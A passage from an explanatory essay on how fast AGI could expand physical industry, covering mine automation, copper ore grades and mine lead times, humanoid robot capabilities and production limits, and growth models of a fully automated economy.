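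Resolute itself estimated a productivity gain of only 15–20%, according to Freight News' *Autonomous mining operation quantifies productivity gains*. A later plan, reported in London South East's *Resolute Mining updates Syama life of mine production plan*, projected about 264,000 ounces a year at a cost of just under $1,000 an ounce. For 2026, the company expected around 195,000 ounces from Syama, including its open pits.

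Automation probably wasn't the main reason for the shortfall, because the mine also had problems that better loaders wouldn't have solved. In late 2019, a crack in the roaster, which burns sulphur out of the underground ore, halted processing for weeks. In 2026, dangerous roads in Mali delayed equipment that the company needed to reach richer ore.

Other companies have automated underground work more cautiously. According to AusIMM (2025), Gold Fields' Granny Smith mine in Australia runs six autonomous trucks during shift changes, when the tunnels would otherwise be idle.

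### What people still do

No large mine runs without people on site. Mechanics repair the machines and change truck tyres that can weigh several tonnes. Other workers load explosives into blast holes, move power cables, extend pipes and take samples. In the processing plant, the steel plates inside the grinding mills wear out within months, and a crew has to stop each mill for days to replace them. Driverless trucks add jobs, such as cleaning sensors and keeping the wireless network running.

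AGI could help with much of this by predicting which bearing will fail, ordering the part and showing an inexperienced worker how to fit it. That would shorten breakdowns, but a person or machine would still have to do the physical work. Engineers could also make mines easier to maintain by designing trucks whose worn modules a simple machine can swap, as Yimin's stations already swap batteries. However, replacing the equipment at existing mines would take years.

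### Why does copper need so much rock?

A mine run entirely by robots would still have to move and grind the same amount of rock. Copper companies have used up much of the richest ore near the surface, and over the past few decades they have mostly developed deeper deposits with less copper per tonne. Typical ore now contains about 0.5% copper, so producing a tonne of copper requires about 200 tonnes of ore, plus the removal of any barren rock that covers it.

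Grinding this ore takes a lot of energy. Engineers estimate how much with Bond's formula:

W = 10 × W_i × (1/√P − 1/√F)

W is the energy in kilowatt-hours per tonne, W_i measures how hard the rock is to break, and F and P are the particle sizes before and after, in micrometres. If W_i is 14, a reasonable value for copper ore, reducing 10-centimetre lumps to 150-micrometre grains takes about 11 kilowatt-hours per tonne. The table applies the formula to different ores and assumes that the plant recovers all the copper.

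| Copper in the ore | Ore per tonne of copper | Grinding energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 3.65% (the 2020 estimate for Mingomba) | 27 tonnes | 300 kilowatt-hours |
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 1,100 kilowatt-hours |
| 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 2,200 kilowatt-hours |
| 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 4,400 kilowatt-hours |

Poor ore often has smaller mineral grains too, so the plant has to grind it finer. Grinding to 75 micrometres takes 43% more energy than grinding to 150. The chemistry is easier, because burning off the sulphur in common copper minerals releases more energy than it takes to free the metal.

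If copper production doubled while the copper content of the ore halved, mines would have to process four times as much ore. Each tonne of metal would require more trucks, mills and power because the ore would contain less copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that copper mines would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output after the economy had doubled a few times.

Nearly all the ore ends up as tailings, the wet, finely ground waste. If each tonne of ore uses up half a tonne of water, a tonne of copper takes about 100 tonnes of water, which is a serious problem in a desert like northern Chile's. Companies usually store tailings behind dams. One collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019, killing about 270 people. Robots could build dams faster, but wet tailings need time to drain, and raising a dam too quickly can make it unstable.

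### What could better technology change?

Grinding could in principle use much less energy, because only a few per cent of a mill's energy goes into creating new surfaces in the rock and most of the rest becomes heat. Mines can also use sensors to reject rock with little copper before it reaches the mill. If this removed 30% of the rock but only 3% of the copper, grinding energy per tonne of copper would fall by about 28%. Such sorting works only where the copper is unevenly distributed.

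Some deposits could produce copper without digging. A company would pump a liquid through the ore underground to dissolve the copper, then bring the liquid back up through wells. This avoids trucks, mills and tailings dams, but the liquid has to reach the mineral and must not escape into drinking water. Plans for one Australian project assume it would recover only 30–60% of the copper. AGI could search for better liquids and predict how they would flow, but the tests are slow because a liquid may need months to seep through a realistic sample.

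Old mine waste is another source of copper. In Zambia, Konkola Copper Mines has ordered a $498 million plant to extract 70,000 tonnes of copper a year from its existing tailings, according to Mining Weekly's *Zambia's KCM signs $498m deal with Chinese firm for copper recovery plant* (2026). That is about $7,100 per tonne of annual output, similar to Mingomba's $7,700 ($2.3 billion for 300,000 tonnes a year), but the tailings are already at the surface and already ground.

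### Expanding existing mines

S&P's lead-time figures describe new mines, and Manalo left out some smaller operations that would rely on a nearby mine's infrastructure. An existing mine can often expand much faster because it already has a road, power, water, trained staff and a well-studied deposit, and it may only need to amend its permits.

The Kamoa-Kakula copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo took much longer to open than to expand. Geologists discovered its first deposit in 2008, and it began producing copper 13 years later, in 2021. By mid-2024, about three years after that, its owners had expanded its processing capacity from about 4 million tonnes of ore a year to about 14 million.

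Seismic activity and flooding then stopped operations at the mine in 2025. In August 2026, Zijin, which owns just over 44% of the mine, expected its share of output to fall by as much as 57,000 tonnes that year, according to Mining Weekly's *Zijin says copper target under pressure after Congo mine flood* (2026). For the whole mine, that would be about 130,000 tonnes.

Lubambe, the mine next to Mingomba, had similar problems on a smaller scale. In 2018, its new owner planned to raise output above 40,000 tonnes a year within two years, according to Engineering News' *EMR Capital plans to double output at Zambia's Lubambe copper mine*. In 2022, the mine produced 17,310 tonnes. In *Lubambe Copper Mines Limited Extract from 2023 Annual Report* (2023), part-owner ZCCM-IH blames weak rock, water, the pandemic and waste rock mixing with the ore. Production improved after the managers changed the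 mining method, so better engineering helped.

AGI could increase metal production soonest by improving and expanding existing mines, then by opening deposits that geologists have already drilled. Long lead times delay the first extra metal, but they don't by themselves cap the industry's growth, because companies can start many mines at once.

The last column of the table below gives rough guesses for a large open-pit copper mine with plenty of money, machines and workers or robots. If no permits were needed, the time from discovery to first output would be about three years, compared with 16 today. Permits that took two years, as in Canada or Australia, would bring the total to about five. With American permits, it could still take ten or more.

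| Stage | Duration today | What AGI could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 12.4 years on average for copper, including waiting and some permits | Waits between rounds of drilling, uninformative holes and most design time | 1.5 to 2 years to drill, test the ore and measure water through the seasons |
| Permits | About 2 years in Canada and Australia, 7 to 10 in the United States, partly alongside other stages | Writing and checking applications | No physical minimum, but hearings, negotiations and lawsuits |
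| Decision and finance | 1.4 years on average for copper | Most of the analysis | The owner's decision, which could take days |
| Construction | 2.4 years on average for copper | Design errors and poor scheduling | 1 to 1.5 years, or several for a deep underground mine |
| Build-up to full output | Often a year or more after the first metal | Slow diagnosis of faults | Several months to uncover enough ore and replace faulty parts |
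| Expansion of an existing mine | Often 1 to 3 years | Most design time and poor scheduling | About a year to deliver and install equipment |

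## Can robots do the manual work, and how fast could they be produced?

Much of the work people still do at mines and building sites, such as pulling cables and replacing worn parts, needs hands. Designing a special machine for each task would take a very long time, but a general-purpose robot could do many of these tasks.

A robot that does manual work needs control software to turn what it senses into movements. It also needs hardware, including hands, touch sensors, batteries and actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints). AGI could improve the software and copy the improvement to every robot overnight. Better hardware would take longer, because engineers have to test it for wear and factories have to make it.

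### How do robots learn a task?

The usual control program is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Early versions learnt only by imitating recorded demonstrations, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Newer ones, called vision-language-action models, start with a network that has already learnt from internet data how images relate to words. Before it is trained on any robot data, this network can recognise a sock but can't make a robot turn it inside out.

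To teach the network, an operator steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and joint movements. The network then learns to reproduce the movements. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, needed 176 successful demonstrations for the sock, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

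Data like this is much scarcer than text. Billions of people had put text online before anyone trained a language model on it, but nobody had recorded how hard plumbers grip a pipe. Videos don't show forces. It is also generally very hard to work out three-dimensional movements from flat images, according to the roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

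Simulation can replace some of the missing data. It works well for running and dancing because the floor doesn't move. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with more than 20 for the fastest robot a year earlier. A bag of crisps is much harder to simulate because it changes shape in the hand. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* describes companies that pay people to wear sensors at work, and a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where AgiBot collects data from remote-controlled robots in settings such as a mock convenience store.

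Robots could also collect training data while doing their jobs. If 10,000 robots each recorded for an hour a day, they would collect 10,000 hours of data daily, compared with the eight hours used for the sock. One robotics executive told the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gathers video, but that seems like an overestimate. Working nonstop, they would record 240,000 hours a day, while people upload 720,000 hours a day to YouTube at its long-quoted rate of 500 hours a minute.

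AGI might need far fewer demonstrations. The same article reports that OpenAI's Astra, which isn't designed to control robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. This suggests that general reasoning helps with controlling movement, although small errors matter much less when painting a picture than when fitting a bolt.

### How well do they do on unfamiliar tasks?

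In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household tasks that he expected to be hard for robots, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence's robots did ten of them within three and a half months, but they succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. In January 2026, Holson set harder tasks, including making a bed and hammering a nail. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

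Physical Intelligence was testing its own robots on tasks it had trained them to do. Independent tests on real robots are rarer, partly because laboratories have few robots and set them up differently, according to *X2Real* (2026). Many researchers therefore use simulated tasks. The results below come from *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) and *LM-X* (2026), which tests a new control model against an existing one.

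| Test | Preparation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on real robots (*LM-X*, the developers' own test) | Training on each task | 73.5% for the new model, 50.7% for the existing one |
| LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks (*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*) | Training with 50 demonstrations | 94–98% for four models |
| RoboCasa, another simulated set (same source) | Training with 50 demonstrations | 36–50% for the same four models |
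| Tasks that need common sense (*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*) | None | No more than 30% on any task for five models |

The four models that score nearly perfectly on LIBERO fail at least half the time on RoboCasa, so a high score on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict how a robot will perform elsewhere. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* found that five models with very different designs tended to fail in the same ways. It suggests that the data is the problem, because all five had trained on the same robot recordings, which contain few situations like those in the test. If so, a better design alone won't help much, but more varied data could.

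Long jobs require much higher reliability. A robot that succeeds at 52% of steps would complete ten in a row about once in 700 attempts, unless it could detect its mistakes and retry. It would need to get 99.9% of steps right to complete a 100-step repair nine times in ten. Physical Intelligence's latest model also has a memory of only about the last 15 minutes of its actions. AGI could probably handle the memory and planning, since neither requires a body.

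### Control or hardware?

Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoids more than poor hardware does. The best evidence for this comes from robots that people control remotely. Physical Intelligence's operators steered a robot through the sock task 176 times, so its body was clearly good enough. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently because people were controlling them remotely. But the sock recordings also show a limit of the hardware. Even with a human in charge, 176 socks took eight hours, or nearly three minutes each. A person using their own hands would take seconds, though some of the difference may be due to the awkwardness of remote control.

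Touch is the biggest hardware weakness. The Hindustan Times article says that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity, but Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told the newspaper that they can't match human sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Antena 3's *Bloomberg*, a Romanian summary of a Bloomberg feature, rates robot dexterity lower and reports that even the most advanced metal fingers struggle with shoelaces and keys.

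The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra's debate with Lee, summarised Brooks's argument as saying that robots don't have the sensors to record what human hands feel. If so, companies couldn't collect the right training data, which would make touch a control problem too. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

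Short battery life is easier to fix. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Swappable packs would mostly solve the problem, as they have for the electric trucks at the Yimin coal mine.

Wear takes longer to deal with. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends every five seconds would need more than three years of nonstop work to bend that many times. A test machine that bends the wire once a second could do it in under eight months, but it wouldn't reproduce the dust and knocks of a mine.

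Control is now the main limit on jobs that a simple gripper can do, because people can already do them by steering the same robots. For threading cables or finding a loose screw by feel, hardware matters at least as much. Durability could be a bigger obstacle than either, but companies publish too little about it to tell.

### What jobs do humanoids have?

Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records. Its robot, Digit, walks on birdlike legs and uses gripper-like hands to carry plastic boxes called totes around warehouses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours and have moved over 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility lists three robots at GXO. If they moved 100,000 totes over two years, each moved about 46 a day, which a person could probably do in an hour.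 Neither Agility nor GXO has published the robots' hours at the warehouse, so they may have worked faster for only part of each day.

GXO's chief executive says the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. It has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of its next model, but the order comes from a related party and depends on the robot meeting certain requirements.

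Nobody publishes how many hours robots run between failures on average, or how often a person has to step in. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a factory robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error. But a robot that failed every three hours on average would still have about a 7% chance of getting through eight hours without a failure. AGIBOT (2026), which makes the G2, claims a success rate above 99% at about 13 seconds per cycle in a car-parts factory. At exactly 99%, the robot would fail nearly three times an hour.

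In an 11-month test at a BMW plant, humanoids from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). That is about 72 parts an hour, but only about 26 hours of work a week. Humanoids in early deployments are less than half as efficient as human workers, according to research cited in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robots Are Falling Short on Efficiency*.

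Estimates of how many humanoids exist also differ. The International Federation of Robotics counted 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, according to 444's *Marketing vs. valóság* (2026), compared with 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, estimates that customers installed 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were really working. The federation counts only robots that can operate autonomously, which may explain part of the difference.

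Humanoid robot shipments are rising fast. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more shipments in the first half of 2026 than any of these estimates gives for all of 2025. But the research firm Counterpoint says more than 60% of shipments in those six months were for entertainment, data collection or research.

### How many could factories make?

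Even if AGI solved robot control tomorrow, there would still be very few robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026, for Epoch AI) starts from current output and estimates how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
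| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the growth trend for humanoid robots, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They use wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up growth. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, about a 2.2-fold rise in the yearly growth factor. In the most comparable cases, the factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. They conclude that a similar shock could cut the doubling time for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones to 10 to 16 months.

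Damon Binder, who models the growth of automated industry, cites those doubling times, but they describe a response to a shock that hasn't happened. On today's trends, the doubling times are 33 to 98 months. The range he cites is also less certain than it looks, because applying the multiples of 1.4 and 2.2 directly to each type of robot gives about 8 to 20 months. Those multiples also leave out the two extreme cases, synthetic rubber (4.65 times) and small drones after the invasion of Ukraine (1.2 times).

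The first delay is building or converting factories. With unlimited money, building a new one would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American carmakers could convert existing plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. Denain and Rivière base this mainly on the assumption that Agility's factory will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, while it currently makes 500 at most. The estimate is still reasonable, because car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume for robots.

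Parts could run short too. The scarcest are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at the joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The table shows how many humanoids robot makers could build each year if they bought the entire world supply of each part.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Drive heavily loaded joints such as thighs | 500,000 |
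| Cycloidal reducers | Often drive elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Fit into tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | Measure twisting force and joint position | 1,250,000 each |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Provide controlled movement | 4,545,000 |

Other industries also need these parts, so the real limits are lower. But making reducers doesn't require a clean room, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to roughly quadruple output by 2030. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

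Binder quotes that same range for 2030, but that range is for the supply of reducers. The study's overall estimate, which also allows for factory delays, is lower. If the shock came at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Production of 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if reducer supply grows very quickly and factories open on time, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

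These estimates assume fairly simple hands. LinkerBot supplies more than 80% of the advanced robot hands in use and plans to double its capacity to 10,000 a month, according to Antena 3. That would be enough for 60,000 two-handed robots a year, or 4% of the study's low estimate of 1.5 million. If most jobs need dexterous hands, hands could become scarcer than reducers. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building more robots, so AGI could produce robots faster than they estimate once the first few million were at work.

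### When could machines manage without people?

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself with no human help within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Much of this gap comes from their different views of robots.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, using general-purpose robots for the many jobs that nobody would design a special machine for. If control is the main limit, she argues, the humanoids now in production already count as usable bodies. Once capable humanoids exist and their production doubles every year, people should extrapolate that trend as they do for solar panels.

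Lee agrees that growth in manufacturing is predictable once it starts, but says progress in reliability isn't. A robot wouldn't be worth buying if its elbow motor wore out after a week. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Lee also thinks companies will have little reason to replace the last workers. A cheap machine bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if someone sets a box of parts beside it, so he expects automation to reach 95–99% of the work in many jobs and stay there for a long time. People would do the rest in scattered places such as mines, forests and telephone poles. Lee guesses that an AI-run society would still need tens of millions of these workers. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands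 of people.

His doubt about whether it will ever happen comes from biology. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may likewise never match a hand that heals after a cut. The small biological machines Cotra imagines might avoid this problem.

Production alone probably wouldn't take 50 years. If manufacturers were making 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled their output every year, they would have built 100 million within six to nine years of the demand shock. Even Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for this step is far shorter than his median. His median therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to develop a prototype as capable as a human body, make it durable and automate the last 1% of the work.

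Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments are rising that fast, and Unitree, one of the largest makers, cut its average price by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000. But most of the robots aren't doing the kind of work he has in mind, and companies don't publish the repair records that would be most useful to him. Cotra would also like someone to count the people needed to keep today's AI systems running and track how that number changes. She guesses it is tens of millions.

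## How fast could an automated industry build more of itself?

Once robots can do every job in a factory, the number of workers no longer limits the number of factories. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines, along with the buildings, metal and electricity they need. Forethought made rough estimates of this speed in 2025. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has since built a much more detailed model, which he summarises in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

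### Forethought's estimates

Forethought argues that AI might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers, before there are many robots. Individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms would produce about three times as much, and the manual workforce would roughly double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

All three numbers seem too high. The first comes from studies in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Only about one worker in 700 is that good, and AI would have to bring everyone up to that level. The second comes from comparing an average firm with one about two standard deviations better, but the best firms may owe part of their lead to better machines, which AI advice can't supply. Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity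 gap between plants to things that AGI could change, such as management. The third could be right for a rich country where half of workers have desk jobs, but worldwide, manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Also, if a steelworks already runs its furnaces most of the week, better direction of its staff by AI can't make it pour ten times as much steel.

Forethought then estimates how fast robots and other machinery could double once they work without people. Its preferred method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought writes "billions" instead of "trillions" and inverts the ratio, but its worked examples make the intended calculation clear.) At that rate, factories take about 2.1 years to produce as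 much value as they contain. Forethought expects superhuman management to cut this by a factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less.

The 2.1 years is a payback time. If new machines start making more machines immediately, the stock doubles sooner, in about 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.4 years. But doubling takes longer if we include replacing worn-out equipment and building the power stations that factories depend on, which need far more capital per dollar of output. The starting figure of about two years is therefore reasonable, and the final figure of one year depends on the assumed gain from better management.

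Forethought's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. It assumes that the robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which is a $40,000 wage multiplied by three for working day and night and by two for working better than the average person. The robot would then pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to one or two years, because new factories cost more than space in existing ones and building them in a hurry is expensive. It then halves the result, because AI would do the office work that goes into making a robot. Forethought is right to give this method less weight, because a robot's payback time is a poor measure of how fast the steelworks and power stations it depends on can multiply.

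Both methods give a doubling time of about a year. But Forethought's appendix, after considering how the real world would differ, concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. One of Forethought's authors acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that the estimates assume people reinvest everything the machines produce. The economy now reinvests about 20% of its output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

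### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Binder calculates the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. He starts with input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. He combines the most detailed American tables, which cover 2017, with records of the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

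Suppose an economy has only two industries, a steelworks and a machine works. It has 100 identical machines, and a tenth of them wear out each year. A machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine works builds two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel.

With 50 machines in each industry, the steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the machine works to build 100 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. If new machines start work immediately, it doubles in 0.69 / 0.9 years, or about nine months.

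The economy would grow more slowly with any other division of the machines. If 80 machines were in the steelworks and 20 in the machine works, the steelworks would make 1,600 tonnes of steel, but the machine works could use only 400 tonnes, enough to build 40 machines. Ten of those would replace machines that wore out, so the economy would grow at a rate of 0.3.

With more industries, the same reasoning gives a set of equations:

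x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in making that output, such as the steel in a machine. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the extra equipment that every industry needs to grow at rate g. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the only value of g that balances these equations with positive output in every industry. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. The same calculation gives the mix of industries that can sustain it, which in the example was half steelmaking and half machine-building.

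### What the model finds for existing methods

*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves these equations for 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but nothing else about production changes. A $30,000 robot working nearly all the time replaces about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 employees.

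The table shows growth rates per year. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI are free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and AI have a price | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and oil and gas wells need twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
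| New buildings take six months on average to enter service, and equipment one month | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. With mining costs and delays but no consumption, the growth rate in the middle column is 0.59 a year, so output grows by about 80% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. Once people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. The top row also casts doubt on Forethought's tenfold gain from directing human workers, because running every plant every hour of the week raises the growth rate only 2.3-fold.

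In the model, each robot pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy still takes about a year to double because everything else takes longer to reproduce. The cost of computing is less certain because it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also stresses this uncertainty, along with the unknown cost of robot hardware. Binder writes that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would not significantly affect the growth rate. The economy would still grow extremely fast, but his own calculation shows the rate falling from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18.

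The result isn't peculiar to the United States. Using less detailed tables for 18 rich countries, and assuming free labour, Binder gets growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of faulty data. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, which has more industry than any other country, but he expects its growth rate to be somewhat higher because it uses more labour and less machinery.

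### Would poorer ore slow it down?

Rapid growth would force mines to dig poorer ore, so the model assumes they would need more equipment per tonne of metal. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need about 800 million tonnes more. Mining that much would lower the typical ore from about 0.5% copper to 0.37%, and mines would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal as they do today. In an economy five times as large, the ore would contain about 0.25% copper, and mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne as today.

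This hardly affects growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Binder's realistic estimate for all metals together is a fall of about 0.02. Oil matters much more, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, forcing industry to switch to other energy sources.

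But a small share of output doesn't guarantee enough copper. If copper use kept growing in proportion to the economy, an economy ten times as large would need about 7,200 million tonnes of new copper. Binder cites estimates of 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. Industry would therefore have to substitute other materials for most copper after about three doublings. Aluminium is the obvious choice, since most overhead power lines already use it and aluminium motors are only about 1.3 times as large as copper ones with the same output. An economy that switched early could keep growing, but it would no longer be using 2017 production methods.

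### What delays do to growth

A half-built factory uses up steel and concrete but produces nothing. The faster the economy grows, the more output it loses by waiting for factories to be finished. A simple formula shows how much construction time slows growth.

Suppose every unit of working equipment produces a units of new equipment a year, but each new unit takes T years to enter service. The equipment that starts work today was made T years ago, when there was less equipment to make it. If K(t) is the amount in service at time t, it grows at the rate

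dK/dt = a × K(t − T)

If K grows steadily at rate g, then K(t − T) is smaller than K(t) by a factor of e^(−gT). That gives

g = a × e^(−gT)

Since g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With a = 0.8 and T = 1 year, g is about 0.49, because 0.8 × e^(−0.49) is also about 0.49. A one-year delay therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 17.

T is usually shorter than the construction time because builders use materials gradually. Steel delivered on the first day of a one-year project sits for a year before the project is finished, but a machine installed on the last day can be used right away. Binder's average of six months for buildings therefore corresponds to about a year of construction.

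Mines can take much longer. A critic of Forethought's estimates objected that exploring a deposit and studying whether to mine it takes more than a decade, and that planning and building the mine takes about four more years, so metal supplies couldn't keep up with robots that doubled every year. One of Forethought's authors replied that a three-year construction time doesn't mean a three-year doubling time, because robots that double every year can build eight times as many mines in each three-year period as in the one before.

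The delay formula can test this reply. Binder estimates that mining makes up about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings. Suppose mines are a share m of all new capital and only they are slow. To have enough mines when the economy is larger, builders have to start e^(gT) times as many as it needs now, so the formula becomes

g × (1 − m + m × e^(gT)) = a

| What is delayed | Delay | Growth rate | Doubling time |
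|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.80 | 0.9 years |
| All equipment and buildings | 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| All equipment and buildings | 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| Only mines (4% of new capital) | 3 years | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Only mines | 5 years | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| Only mines | 16 years | 0.25 | 2.8 years |

Forethought is right that a three-year delay doesn't cap growth. Even if everything took three years to enter service, the economy would double every 2.2 years. If only mines took that long, it would double in about 13 months. Builders would then have to start enough mines for an economy seven times its current size, so mines would take up more than a fifth of all investment.

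But the formula describes an economy that has already been growing steadily and has many mines in development. Those mines won't exist when AGI arrives, so the critic is right about the first few years, when extra metal would have to come mostly from mines already open or under construction. The last row of the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because companies would have to start exploring 16 years before anyone needed the metal, for an economy more than 50 times as large as the one they were in.

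### How long would the first doubling take?

All these growth rates assume that the economy already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy doesn't.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

Most of today's output is consumer goods and services, which can't be used to build factories. As in the two-industry example, the economy has too few machines in the machine works, so it first has to build more machine works.

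Binder models this change with a simplified set of 71 industries. He assumes that robots can do all the work from the first day and that people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. A planning program allocates each industry's output so that the economy reaches the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of equipment. Since every industry needs energy, Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

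If new equipment entered service immediately and plants ran round the clock, the first doubling of energy production would take 2.4 years. If equipment took an average of half a year to enter service and half of output were reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years. The second would take another 2.3, because the economy would then have the machinery it lacked at the start. With a one-year delay and 30% of output reinvested, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. Binder considers four to five years most plausible.

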